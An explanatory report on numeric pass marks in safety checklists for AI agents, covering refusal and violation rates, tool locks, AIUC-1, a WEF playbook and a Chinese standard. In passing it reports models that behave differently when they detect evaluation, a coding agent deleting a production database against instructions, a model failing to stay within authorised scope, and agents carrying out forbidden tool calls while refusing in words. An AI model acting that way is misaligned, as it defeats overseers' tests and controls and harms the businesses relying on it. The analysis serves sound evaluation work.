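# Numeric thresholds in safety checklists for AI agents, and the evidence behind them

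## What agent safety checklists are and what their numbers claim

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, not only by writing answers. Companies use agents to update customer records, run code or pay out money, and some use a checklist to decide whether an agent is fit for that work. Some of these checklists include numeric thresholds, such as completing 95 percent of tasks correctly or refusing 100 percent of forbidden requests. The meaning of these numbers depends on a few terms that vendors, researchers and standards bodies use differently.

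### Agents, checklists and thresholds

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes this and describes common features instead. Agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. The OECD's explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for several agents that work together. The most useful definition for testing is in the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus the surrounding software that gives the model its tools. Under this definition,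 a test score applies to the whole system. If the tools or instructions change, the old score is for a different agent, even if the model's name is the same.

A checklist standard is a list of requirements, each marked as met or not met, that an agent must pass before or during use. Many have no numbers. Solace's *Production Readiness Checklist*, for companies that run agents on its software, consists of yes/no statements, each with a target state. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Safety Checklist* (2026) includes the question "Is there measurable accuracy benchmarking?" but no minimum score.

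A threshold is the score at which a requirement counts as met. It reduces a measurement to pass or fail, so under a threshold of 95 percent, an agent that scores 94 fails just as one that scores 40 does. An accuracy floor is the minimum share of tasks an agent must do correctly. Zero tolerance means that one observed violation fails the agent. The two often appear together. For example, *Launch readiness*, a web page, sets floors of 80, 90 or 95 percent depending on the stakes and requires 100 percent on critical cases at every level.

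Zero tolerance usually applies to a red line, something the agent must never do or say, whatever the request. Policy debates use "red line" for broader prohibitions. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by members of its council on the future of AI, lists prohibitions such as self-replication and breaking into computer systems. It says a red line should be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. It also distinguishes ways people must not use AI from things a system must not do even when asked.

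Checklists also include behavioural red lines, but for smaller harms. Oversai, a vendor with a release checklist for customer-service agents, lists "unsupported refunds" among the things an agent should avoid, and advises teams to define critical failures separately from ordinary ones. This sort of red line does poorly on severity and universality, because a bad refund is not a catastrophe and refund rules differ from shop to shop. It can do well on clarity, because a payment log shows whether the money was sent. By contrast, advice on weapons of mass destruction is plainly severe but, as the Forum's writers concede, hard to define.

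### A refund agent

An imaginary online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, and either issues a refund through a payment tool or passes the case to staff. The shop has two red lines. The agent must never send a refund to a card other than the one used for the purchase, and must never refund more than the price paid. Before launch, the shop's testers give the agent 50 requests designed to make it cross one of those lines, and 100 ordinary cases.

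The agent refused all 50 red-line tests and handled 95 of the 100 ordinary cases correctly. If the shop's checklist requires at least 95 percent accuracy and allows no red-line violations, the agent passes.

### Refusal, violation and over-refusal

The refusal rate is the share of requests in a test set that the agent declines. Suppose a customer writes that her old card is closed and asks for the money to be sent to a new one. The agent should decline, and if it does, the request counts toward the refusal rate.

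The violation rate is the share of red-line tests in which the agent does the forbidden thing. For example, someone who claims to be the shop's manager might ask for a 400-euro refund on a 40-euro order. If the agent pays it, the test counts as a violation, however the agent words its reply.

The over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the agent wrongly declines. For example, an agent might refuse a refund to a customer whose blender arrived cracked because his story resembles a common fraud. Researchers measure this rate on harmless requests that sound suspicious. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts indirect refusals as well as direct ones. An agent that declined every request would score 100 percent on refusal with no violations, but it would be useless.

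It is tempting to read the violation rate off the refusal rate by subtracting from 100. That doesn't work, because words and actions can come apart. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the number of red-line tests that end in each of these ways:

| | No forbidden refund goes out | A forbidden refund goes out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declines in words | *a* | *b* |
| The agent does not decline | *c* | *d* |

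For *n* tests, the refusal rate is (*a* + *b*)/*n* and the violation rate is (*b* + *d*)/*n*. The two rates add up to 100 percent only if *b* equals *c*.

Both cases occur in practice. For *b*, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that decline a harmful request after already issuing the tool call, with a combined rate of 33.6 percent over seven models. Those calls were only searches, which are less serious than payments, but refusing after a payment would not help the shop. Box *c* holds agents that neither refuse nor act, but ask a question, misunderstand, or hand the case to staff. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Command R 7B, that called a tool on just 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls broke a rule. Its violation rate was low partly because it seldom acted, and it was sluggish with harmless requests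 too.

A test in plain chat is an even worse guide. Gupta and colleagues gave five models matched versions of the same harmful requests, with and without tools. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool version. The percentages are weak evidence about current commercial agents, because these were open-weight models well behind today's best and the tool versions named the tools explicitly. But they do show that chat and tool use need separate tests.

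The refusal rate also depends on the grader, meaning the person, program or AI model that decides whether a response passes. Several choices that look like bookkeeping can move the number:

- How much of a run has to be a refusal. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reproduces the grading prompt for AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. The scorer looks at message text and counts the whole run as a refusal if any single message qualifies. An agent that took four harmful steps and declined the fifth could therefore count as refusing.
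- Why the agent declined. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), "I don't have the tool for that" can count as a refusal alongside "that would be harmful". A shop that connects a payment tool takes the first reason away.
- Which part of the system declined. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the provider's input filter, the model's own written refusal and a filter on the output. On one set of over-refusal prompts, the input filter blocked 17.4 percent of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself declined another 6.2 percent, so roughly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal was the filter's doing.
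- What to do with half-answers. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found partial compliance in 4 percent of responses to harmful requests, next to 17 percent full compliance. A grader has to put those somewhere.

In the invented shop, the testers read both the replies and the payment log, and found that no forbidden refund had gone out. So the refusal rate in the test was 100 percent and the violation rate was zero. The over-refusal rate is unknown because the agent may have wrongly turned customers away in some, all or none of the five ordinary cases it failed.

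### Four questions about one threshold

Evidence for a threshold could mean evidence that someone derived the number from data, that a test can show an agent meets it, that current agents reach it, or that reaching it reduces harm. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

The shop could have derived its 95 percent floor by counting how often its human staff got refunds wrong, calculating what those mistakes cost, and setting the floor where the agent would cost no more than the staff did. A manager could also have chosen the number without any analysis, or given reasons for it without data. *Launch readiness* justifies its 80 percent floor by noting that low-stakes agents only advise and that a user checks what they produce. That is a sensible reason for a lower floor, but it doesn't explain why the floor should be 80 percent rather than 75 or 85, and the page cites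 no error or incident records.

An agent's test score can differ noticeably from its true success rate, so a passing score doesn't by itself show that the agent meets the threshold. The shop's agent got exactly the required 95 of 100 cases right, and one more mistake would have failed it. Statisticians express this uncertainty with an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true failure rate still compatible with the test result at a stated confidence level.

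A minimum score is attainable if current agents can reach it. If none can, the requirement is effectively a ban, and a minimum that every agent reaches doesn't screen any out. Attainability also depends on the tasks used in the test, since an agent that gets 95 percent on simple returns may do much worse on disputed ones.

Harm is the hardest of the four to settle because it takes evidence from outside the test, comparing losses or complaints among agents that met the threshold with those among agents that didn't. An agent that makes five mistakes in a hundred gets the same accuracy score whether those mistakes are refunds that were a euro short or large payments for goods nobody returned. Even a number with no derivation could reduce harm if having to meet it makes a shop run tests it would otherwise have skipped.

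### Three readings of "100 percent"

"The agent refuses 100 percent of forbidden requests" can be a policy goal, meaning that no violation is acceptable. Someone with the authority to decide justifies the goal with an argument about harm and responsibility, and test data can't refute it. A shop may hold that no refund to the wrong card is acceptable while knowing that some will happen, just as a hospital may aim for no wrong-site surgery.

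The same words can be a test result, meaning that the testers saw no violation. A test result needs a record of the test, including the requests, how many times the testers ran each one, the grader, and the exact version of the agent. The number of runs matters because a single pass on a request is weak evidence about the next attempt at the same request. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran a small model, GPT-4o mini, five times on each of 50 simulated airline-service tasks. It succeeded in 29.6 percent of runs, but it succeeded all five times on only 8 percent of tasks.

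The sentence can also be a claim about future behaviour, that no violation will occur. That claim needs more support than the test record, including reasons to think that real customers will resemble the test requests, that nobody will change the agent in the meantime, and that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The last assumption is no longer a safe default, because some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. IMDA tells organisations to test repeatedly and across varied data to catch rare behaviours, and to expect some residual risk even then. The World Economic Forum writers want high-confidence guarantees for red lines, so they look beyond test scores to formal proof or to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by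 evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

A ticked box doesn't show whether the shop has a test result, a goal or a forecast. The shop's 50 refusals are a test result and its zero-tolerance rule is a goal, but a manager who reads "100 percent: met" could easily mistake it for a forecast.

### Asking the model or locking the tool

So far the shop's red lines have depended on the agent declining, but the shop could also enforce them through its tools. If it writes "never refund to a different card" into the agent's instructions, protection depends on the model's behaviour each time. If it instead builds the payment tool to reject any card except the one that paid, the money doesn't move even when the model agrees to the refund.

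Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls these soft and hard enforcement. She uses the term "Pretty Please" policy for a rule that exists only in a prompt, and gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. IMDA also recommends using access controls to block tool calls, in preference to prompts that tell the agent not to make them. NIST lists prompt engineering and tool restrictions together as system-level controls, although only the restrictions still hold when the model ignores its instructions.

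In the airline customer-service tests, the agent had a written policy, but the booking tools would carry out any well-formed command, including cancellations the policy forbade. In 78 percent of the small model's failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. Reddy and colleagues then added gates, short programs that compare each proposed change with the booking records before it goes through. The success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, the gates still intervened in 43 of 250 runs.

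Locks also have faults. With the small model, one of the four gates was right only 5 percent of the time when it blocked a command, so it too caused over-refusal. The gates were also fail-open, meaning that if a gate crashed, the command went through. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems for agents, found many with formal rules but none whose designers had proved that the enforcement was correct. Testers should therefore test a lock by sending forbidden commands straight to the payment tool and checking whether it rejects them. They can learn almost nothing about the risk from how politely the agent declines beforehand.

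The shop can enforce both of its red lines with a software lock, because the order record contains the card and the price. The claim about the cracked blender needs judgement, because no field in the database shows whether the customer is telling the truth. If the shop leaves that judgement to the agent, its protection against false claims depends on the agent declining the right ones.

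## Numbers in company checklists and certification schemes

The online shop can lock its payment tool against refunds to the wrong card, but it still has to decide how many doubtful claims its agent may misjudge. Published documents offer little help in choosing that number. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, requires companies to set thresholds but suggests no figures. AIUC-1, a certificate for agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), requires frequent outside testing, but its published requirements include no pass mark. The web page *Launch readiness* sets floors of 80, 90 and 95 percent but gives no data to support them.

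| Document | Threshold | Required test size | Stated source of the number | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum playbook | Required for each risk tier; the company picks the figure | None | The company's own risk tier and experts | The company, through a recorded change |
| AIUC-1, July 2026 release | No pass mark in the requirements | None; outside tests at least every three months | No pass mark to explain | AIUC revises the standard; companies define their own risk categories |
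| *Launch readiness* | 80, 90 or 95 percent overall; 100 percent on critical cases | None | An argument about stakes, without data | No stated rule |

### The World Economic Forum playbook

The playbook's main tool is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a written record of what one agent may do in one workflow. If the shop used the same agent for refunds and for supplier invoices, it would need two profiles. Each profile has seven parts, covering the agent's role, its setting, its powers, the software controls, the test evidence, the monitoring and the sign-offs. Companies complete these parts over the design, deployment and monitoring phases. Each part has a completion test, a list of what must be in place before it counts as finished. Each phase ends at a phase gate, where the team must meet set conditions and get approval before moving on.

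For the refund agent, the process would go roughly as follows. In the design phase, the shop sorts the agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It lists refunds in a register of consequential events, noting whether staff can reverse them and who approves them. It then assigns the deployment a risk tier and sets thresholds for that tier. In the second phase, testers run the agent in a sandbox, a copy of the real environment where no money moves. The evidence part is complete when the agent has met its thresholds, the tests have covered the consequential events, the results have held up over repeated runs, and the shop has tied the record to the exact version it will release.

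The playbook sets no minimum number of cases or runs, and no figure for how closely repeated runs must agree, so the shop's earlier test, with 50 red-line requests and 100 ordinary cases, may or may not be enough. The owner of the deployment sets the thresholds with developers and experts in the work, and a separate risk owner has to approve the result. A shop could set its accuracy floor at 60 percent and still get through the gate if the right people signed, because their sign-off is the check on an unreasonable threshold.

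Because of the order of the phases, the shop also sets its thresholds before anyone has seen a score, so it can't choose a floor of 93 percent just because the agent got 93. But a team that misses the second gate refines earlier steps until it passes, and the playbook doesn't clearly separate repairing the agent from rewriting the test. If the shop dropped the five ordinary cases that its agent got wrong and reran the rest, the score could rise to 100 percent without the agent being any better. Teams do at least have to log a changed threshold as a new version of the profile and explain why they changed it.

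Leaving the figures out makes sense because the same agent carries different risks depending on whether it can send money, edit records or write to customers. A single threshold would be too strict for some uses and far too lax for others. The playbook instead suggests things a company might measure, including performance against human staff, accuracy, time saved and cost. But "met the deployment thresholds for its risk tier" means almost nothing to an outsider who hasn't seen the thresholds, since one company could report it truthfully with a minimum of 70 percent and another with a minimum of 99 percent.

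The playbook also applies thresholds after launch. Its promotion gates define the evidence a company needs before it gives an agent more authority. The shop might begin with refunds of up to 50 euros and raise the limit once the agent has a record in real use. The launch threshold then matters somewhat less, because a wrong guess about 95 percent does less harm while the agent can only move small sums.

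The Forum and Capgemini drew on working groups, workshops and interviews to write the playbook, so it is decent evidence of what practitioners think a careful process looks like. It is not evidence that companies following the process have fewer accidents, and the profile is too new for anyone to have much data on that.

### AIUC-1

In July 2026, AIUC publicly described its scheme in detail in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response includes the requirements of the 15 July release, which range from data policies to plans for handling failures. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate, counts 51 requirements.

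Six of the requirements concern outside or adversarial testing. They cover attacks on the agent, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks defined by the customer, invented facts, and misuse of tools. For each, the company must arrange tests at least every three months and record the results and fixes. None has a pass mark or a minimum number of tests.

The release does include one performance figure. Companies have to decide which changes to an agent need formal approval, and the release gives a 10 percent shift in test performance, up or down, as an example. This isn't a minimum score, because an agent that has always scored 60 percent could stay at 60 without reaching this threshold. Small losses could also add up. Two successive changes that each lower the score by 9 percent would take an agent from 95 percent to below 79, and neither would reach the threshold unless the company kept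 comparing against the original score.

The release sorts its controls into "shoulds" and "mays". For filters that screen user input, setting confidence thresholds is a "should", while documenting the reasons for those thresholds is a "may". A company could therefore follow every "should" without being able to explain its thresholds.

Publicity about the certificate tends to feature the number of tests. According to ElevenLabs, certification involves more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, with scenarios based on documented AI failures. Its own agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. According to an announcement on Business Wire, UiPath, which sells automation software, earned the certificate after tests on more than 2,000 risk scenarios. The counts may differ because AIUC-1 adjusts its controls to each agent's capabilities. ElevenLabs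 concludes that the tests confirmed its agents' robustness, but the number of tests measures only effort, and the announcement doesn't include how many the agents failed. Three failures would be much stronger evidence of robustness than 300.

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process from the perspective of Schellman, a firm that carries out these audits. AIUC helps the company find and close gaps, then runs its technical tests. The auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether the company conforms. Most organisations finish in four to eight weeks. This process probably makes agents safer, because companies fix problems along the way, but a buyer learns more from the certificate about the repairs and paperwork than about how often the agent fails now.

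AIUC's filing leaves it to the institution that uses an agent to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the shop would still need its own threshold if it bought a certified refund agent. The filing works through a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence would include the settings that restrict the payment tool, the transaction limits, the tool logs, and a test in which assessors try to trigger forbidden actions. A report then records the acceptance criteria and the remaining risk. The filing also recommends that people outside the development team challenge the thresholds.

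Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* looks at who benefits from a certificate. AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The vendor chooses which agent to submit and which auditor to hire. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which charged the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them an incentive against lenient certification, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents.

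The founders' reply has some force, but how much depends on who pays the claims. In the ElevenLabs announcement, AIUC's chief executive credits "leading insurers" with offering the coverage, which suggests that other firms carry at least part of the risk. SafeBase (2026) puts the available coverage at up to 50 million dollars. Even an insurer that pays the claims can profit from an agent that fails often, if the losses are predictable and the premium is high enough. It also has little reason to care about harms that never lead to claims, such as the agent wrongly turning away honest customers.

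Insurance may also explain why there is no pass mark. ElevenLabs says the tests produce the risk profiles that insurers need, and an insurer can use a failure rate to set a price without deciding that any particular rate is too high. But a shop has to decide whether to launch, so it needs the failure rates themselves. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest and to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered.

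### A template with the numbers filled in

*Launch readiness* is the only one of the three documents with a number the shop could copy. Its 100 percent rule applies to critical cases. The people who write the tests label a case as critical when they create it, usually because it covers a hard constraint or a situation in which the agent must stop.

If the refund agent fails one of twenty critical cases, the shop can either repair the agent or decide that the case wasn't critical. The page has no rule about who may remove the label. For high-stakes agents, it requires a safety lead to review every failed non-critical adversarial case and write a specific reason for accepting it. That is a real safeguard, but relabelling would still turn an automatic failure into something one person can approve.

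The page also uses the same three floors for ordinary tasks and for adversarial tests, where testers try to make the agent misbehave. If the refund agent mishandles 5 percent of ordinary cases, and the test cases resemble real ones, about one customer in twenty gets a wrong result. If it fails 5 percent of adversarial cases, fraudsters will look for the trick that works and repeat it, so more than 5 percent of their attempts may succeed. Floors based on expected losses would probably differ between the two kinds of test, so the identical figures look like a convention.

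The sign-off form adds to the uncertainty because it has "100%" printed beside the critical cases but blanks for the overall score and the overall threshold. The person completing the form is presumably meant to copy the threshold from the page's table, but nothing on the form prevents them from writing in a lower one.

Some of the page's other requirements are easier to trust because they don't involve a rate, so a shop can check them without knowing whether 95 percent was the right floor. The owner must be able to switch the agent off without new code, and someone must have tested this and recorded the date and result. An agent that fails two quarterly reviews in a row, with no clear way to fix it, goes out of service.

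### Release criteria at AI developers

At least one company that builds the underlying models has published numeric limits for its release decisions. xAI, which develops the Grok models, included two in the August 2025 version of its Risk Management Framework. To qualify for deployment, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for dangerous information that it should decline. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to state things they don't believe.

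The first limit is looser than the shop's zero tolerance for forbidden refunds. A model that answered 2 of 50 restricted queries, or 4 percent, would pass xAI's rule, while one forbidden refund in 50 tests would fail the shop's agent. This seems backwards, because dangerous information can do far more harm than a bad refund. A developer may accept some failures because it has other defences, such as filters, or because it considers a limit it can meet more honest than a promise of zero. Neither reason explains why the limit should be 1 in 20.

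MASK is designed to provoke lies, so its score doesn't measure how often a model lies in ordinary use. Even so, a limit of 1 in 2 on dishonesty is very lenient, since a model that lied in 49 percent of the test's scenarios would pass. The figure was probably chosen as a first limit that existing models could meet, not as the amount of lying anyone wanted. Neither figure applies to the shop, because both concern what a model writes, not what an agent does with its tools.

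By contrast, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and the reported reason included no figure. According to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The word "reliably" implies that someone had a standard for how often the model needed to stay in scope. That standard may have been a number or the judgement of people who had read the test records and found them unsatisfactory.

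The two cases suggest that whether a developer publishes a number is separate from how strict it is. Outsiders can check xAI's limits against a test score, but the limits are fairly permissive. OpenAI stopped a release, which is about as strict as a developer can be, but outsiders can't tell from the reported reason whether it would have released a slightly better model.

### How the numbers get set

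A company can set a threshold by calculating it from data, asking experts, following a convention, copying someone else's, or bargaining. Most thresholds probably involve more than one of these.

A company can set the accuracy floor so that the agent's mistakes cost no more than the staff's. Let *h* be the share of refund cases that staff get wrong, *s* the average cost of a staff mistake, and *c* the average cost of an agent mistake. The agent's highest acceptable error rate is then *h* × *s* / *c*. If staff get 4 percent of cases wrong at an average cost of 15 euros, their mistakes cost 60 cents per case handled. If the agent's mistakes cost an average of 12 euros, it can get up to 5 percent of cases wrong, so the floor is 95 percent. If the agent's mistakes cost an average of 30 euros, perhaps because fraudsters have found a weakness in it, the floor rises to 98 percent.

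The figures are invented, and the formula omits some factors, such as the wages the agent saves and the annoyance it causes customers. But it shows how a threshold can be derived from inputs that somebody can check, and how it changes with them. None of the documents above has a threshold of this kind.

The hardest input to estimate is *c*. The shop can count its staff's mistakes from old records, but it has no record of an agent's mistakes until it has used one. Insurers have a similar problem on a larger scale. According to Security & GRC Decoded, a podcast on security and compliance, past loss data goes out of date when models change, and large simulations may have to replace it. Simulations can estimate how often an agent fails, but they are less helpful for estimating what a failure costs, which depends on the customers, the sums involved and how quickly staff notice.

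The playbook uses expert judgement, which may be the best method available for a new kind of agent. A person who has handled refunds for ten years knows which mistakes matter and which ones customers forgive, but might have no basis for saying whether the floor should be 93 or 96 percent. Experts are probably more useful for sorting errors by severity, or for deciding which cases deserve the critical label, than for choosing a floor.

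When nobody has a reason for an exact figure, people pick a conventional one. The floors in *Launch readiness* are round numbers, and the page's argument about stakes supports their order but not their exact values. xAI's 1 in 20 is also a round fraction, and it equals 5%, a customary cut-off in statistics, which may make it seem more scientific than it is.

Companies then copy a convention into places where its original reasons don't apply. A company that adopts a public template gets its numbers too. The template's 80 percent floor is meant for agents whose output a user checks. If the shop applied that floor to an agent that pays out refunds unsupervised, it would lose the user check that made the floor tolerable.

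Bargaining is the least visible of the five, since the record usually contains only the result. For example, a manager who wants to launch this month proposes 90, another who worries about losses proposes 98, and they settle on a number in between. The playbook requires an escalation path for cases where the person who runs the agent and the person accountable for its risk can't agree. If both managers know the business, the number they agree on may balance the harm from delay against the risk of losses quite well. But it also depends on who had more power in the meeting, and a later reader can't tell how much each factor mattered.

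### The case for a number nobody derived

A conventional threshold can still be useful. Suppose the refund agent scores 93 percent the evening before the shop's biggest sale. If the checklist requires "acceptable accuracy", the manager can decide, with the sale in mind, that 93 percent is acceptable. If it requires 95 percent, the agent has failed, and the manager can launch it only by overruling a written rule in front of colleagues. A floor of 94 or 96 percent would have the same effect, because the exact number matters less than the shop having chosen it earlier, when nobody was in a hurry.

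A fixed number also makes it easier to compare versions of the agent, as long as the test stays the same. If the March version scored 96 and the June version scores 91, the shop can see that something went wrong without knowing the ideal minimum score. A numeric threshold is also easier to dispute than a verbal one. Someone who thinks 95 is too low for an agent that handles large refunds can point to the losses it would allow.

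The objection is that a number chosen by convention looks like a measured one. A new manager who finds "95 percent" in the launch record will probably assume that someone worked it out, and may treat 96 as safe and 94 as dangerous when the difference is two cases in a hundred. The number also tends to stay in place after circumstances change. If the shop raises the refund limit from 50 to 500 euros, mistakes cost more and the floor should probably rise too, but nobody will think to revise a figure they believe came from data.

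A team under deadline pressure that can't lower the threshold can still choose easier test cases, drop awkward ones, or rerun the agent until it passes. So a company that fixes the threshold also needs to set the test cases, the number of runs and the grader before it sees any scores.

The shop could easily correct the false impression that the threshold was measured by writing next to the number how it was chosen: "95 percent, chosen by the head of customer service, no loss data yet, review after 1,000 refunds or any change to the refund limit." The threshold would be just as firm on the evening before the sale, and the next manager would know that it was a guess and when to review it.

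## Numbers in the documents of standards bodies and governments

Few official documents set numeric thresholds for AI agents. China has a national standard that includes percentages, but it covers chatbots and other services that generate content, not agents specifically. The EU's AI Act requires companies to set thresholds before they test certain systems but doesn't specify the values. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 specifies how to manage AI but sets no pass mark for any system.

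### Two percentages in a Chinese standard

The clearest official case is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025. China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and Standardization Administration (SAC) issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. It applies to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public, and mainly to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

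The main text sets two safety percentages. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of all 31 listed risks, a share called the qualified rate. A company also may not collect training data from a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" (mainly content with any of 29 of those risks). The company checks a sample from each source before and after collection, and can't train on data that fails the second check.

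The 31 risks form five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, grossly inaccurate content and content that doesn't help the user, mainly concern services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

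The effect of the 5 percent rule depends on what counts as a source, which can be a domain name, a data provider or an open-source dataset. Suppose a publisher runs ten websites of equal size, and 40 percent of the content on one of them is illegal while the other nine are clean. A company that treats the publisher as the source may collect all of the content, because only 4 percent of it is illegal, but a company that treats each domain as a source has to leave out the bad site. A broader definition of a source can therefore loosen the rule, though this may not matter much because the standard also requires companies to filter all training data.

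### The refusal clause and the reference tests

A separate clause requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme, or that obviously induce illegal and unhealthy content, and to answer all others. The clause gives no percentage, but taken literally it means a refusal rate of 100 percent and an over-refusal rate of zero.

The percentages for refusals are in Appendix B, a set of assessment methods that the standard marks "for reference". The appendix describes these tests:

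| What the tester checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of output | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |
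| Training data, checked by people | Not applicable | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent free of the risks |
| Training data, checked by software | Not applicable | 10 percent of the data | At least 98 percent free of the risks |

The drafters combined an absolute rule with a test that tolerates some failures, which is a reasonable way to keep a policy goal separate from a test result. A model can fail to refuse 15 of 300 sampled forbidden questions and still get the expected result. By the same standard, the refund agent could fail two of its 50 red-line tests and pass, since 48 of 50 is 96 percent.

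The limit on over-refusal is the best feature of the design, because a model that refused everything would pass the first refusal test but fail the second. The questions a model should answer must also cover sensitive subjects, including China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, so a company can't pass by blocking every question on them. But the company writes the questions itself, and its history questions could all be harmless ones about dynasties.

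The rates are all averages over the whole sample, which can hide a complete failure on one risk. The bank of 2,000 questions must have at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, so a random half of it could contain only about 25 on each. A model could fail every question on three of those risks, about 75 in all, and still have a qualified rate of over 92 percent if it passed nearly all the rest. The appendix sets a minimum number of questions for each risk but no minimum score. A shop that tests its agent on several kinds of fraud would have the same problem if it reported only the overall rate.

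The standard also doesn't explain why its two rates for training data differ. The stricter rate, 98 percent, applies to software checks, perhaps because keyword lists and classifiers miss things that a person would notice. For model output, however, the rate is 90 percent for both human and software checks.

The clause on training has another weakness. It suggests that one way to make a model safer is to build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and test again. But it does not require the company to keep its training questions out of its final assessment, so a model could learn to handle the known questions and do worse on new ones. The appendix recommends updating the banks at least once a month, which helps if the company writes new questions rather than rewording the old ones.

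### The same figures in four versions

The main percentages are older than the standard. They were already in a draft that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released in October 2023 and that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated. The 5 percent rule for data sources was in that draft too, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The committee kept the figures in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from February 2024, and they reappeared that May in SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), the draft of the national standard. Only their status changed:

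| Version | 90 percent for safe output | 95 and 5 percent for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 draft | Requirement | Requirement |
| February 2024 technical document | Requirement | Requirement |
| May 2024 draft standard | Appendix, for reference | Appendix, for reference |
| April 2025 standard | Requirement | Appendix, for reference |

None of the three later versions gives a reason for any of these percentages. A separate drafting note may contain one, since Chinese standards committees normally write such notes. The drafting organisations include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. People from those companies knew roughly what their models could achieve, so the figures probably reflect a mix of expert judgement and bargaining. That is an inference from the membership, and the round numbers could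 just as well be a convention.

Other requirements did change. Under the October 2023 draft, generated content "shall not contain erroneous content", in effect a limit of zero errors. By February 2024, companies only had to take technical measures to reduce errors, presumably because the drafters saw that no model could meet the original rule. The final standard sets a minimum for safe content but doesn't set one for accuracy.

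The February 2024 document also required companies to take measures such as suspending the service when a user entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. In the May draft and the final standard, the company chooses the number and announces it to users. The authorities again published no explanation for the change. Anyone can check in a few seconds whether a service meets the limit of four clicks to reach the setting that keeps a user's data out of training. That limit, by contrast, stayed in every revision, although the final standard presents it as an example.

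The February 2024 document was also less strict than its list of requirements suggests. A company that missed a requirement could describe what it had tried and how it planned to comply, and its report would conclude that it had "partially" met the requirements. For example, a company whose model had a qualified rate of 89 percent could have submitted its report to the regulator with an explanation. In the final standard's appendix, missing any expected result makes that item non-compliant, apart from a few optional ones.

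### Who runs the test

The February 2024 document let companies do the safety assessment in-house or hire an outside agency. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the May 2024 draft, that according to people in the industry almost no company hires one. An in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative and of the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal part. This gives the signers a personal reason to be careful, but it doesn't add an independent check.

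The standard is recommended, so it isn't legally binding by itself. Most of its force comes from a separate requirement that services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people file or register with the internet regulator. The standard's introduction lists this procedure as one of its uses. MLex (2026) reported that 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing by the end of 2025. A company could in principle ignore the 90 percent figure, but it would have to persuade the regulator some other way.

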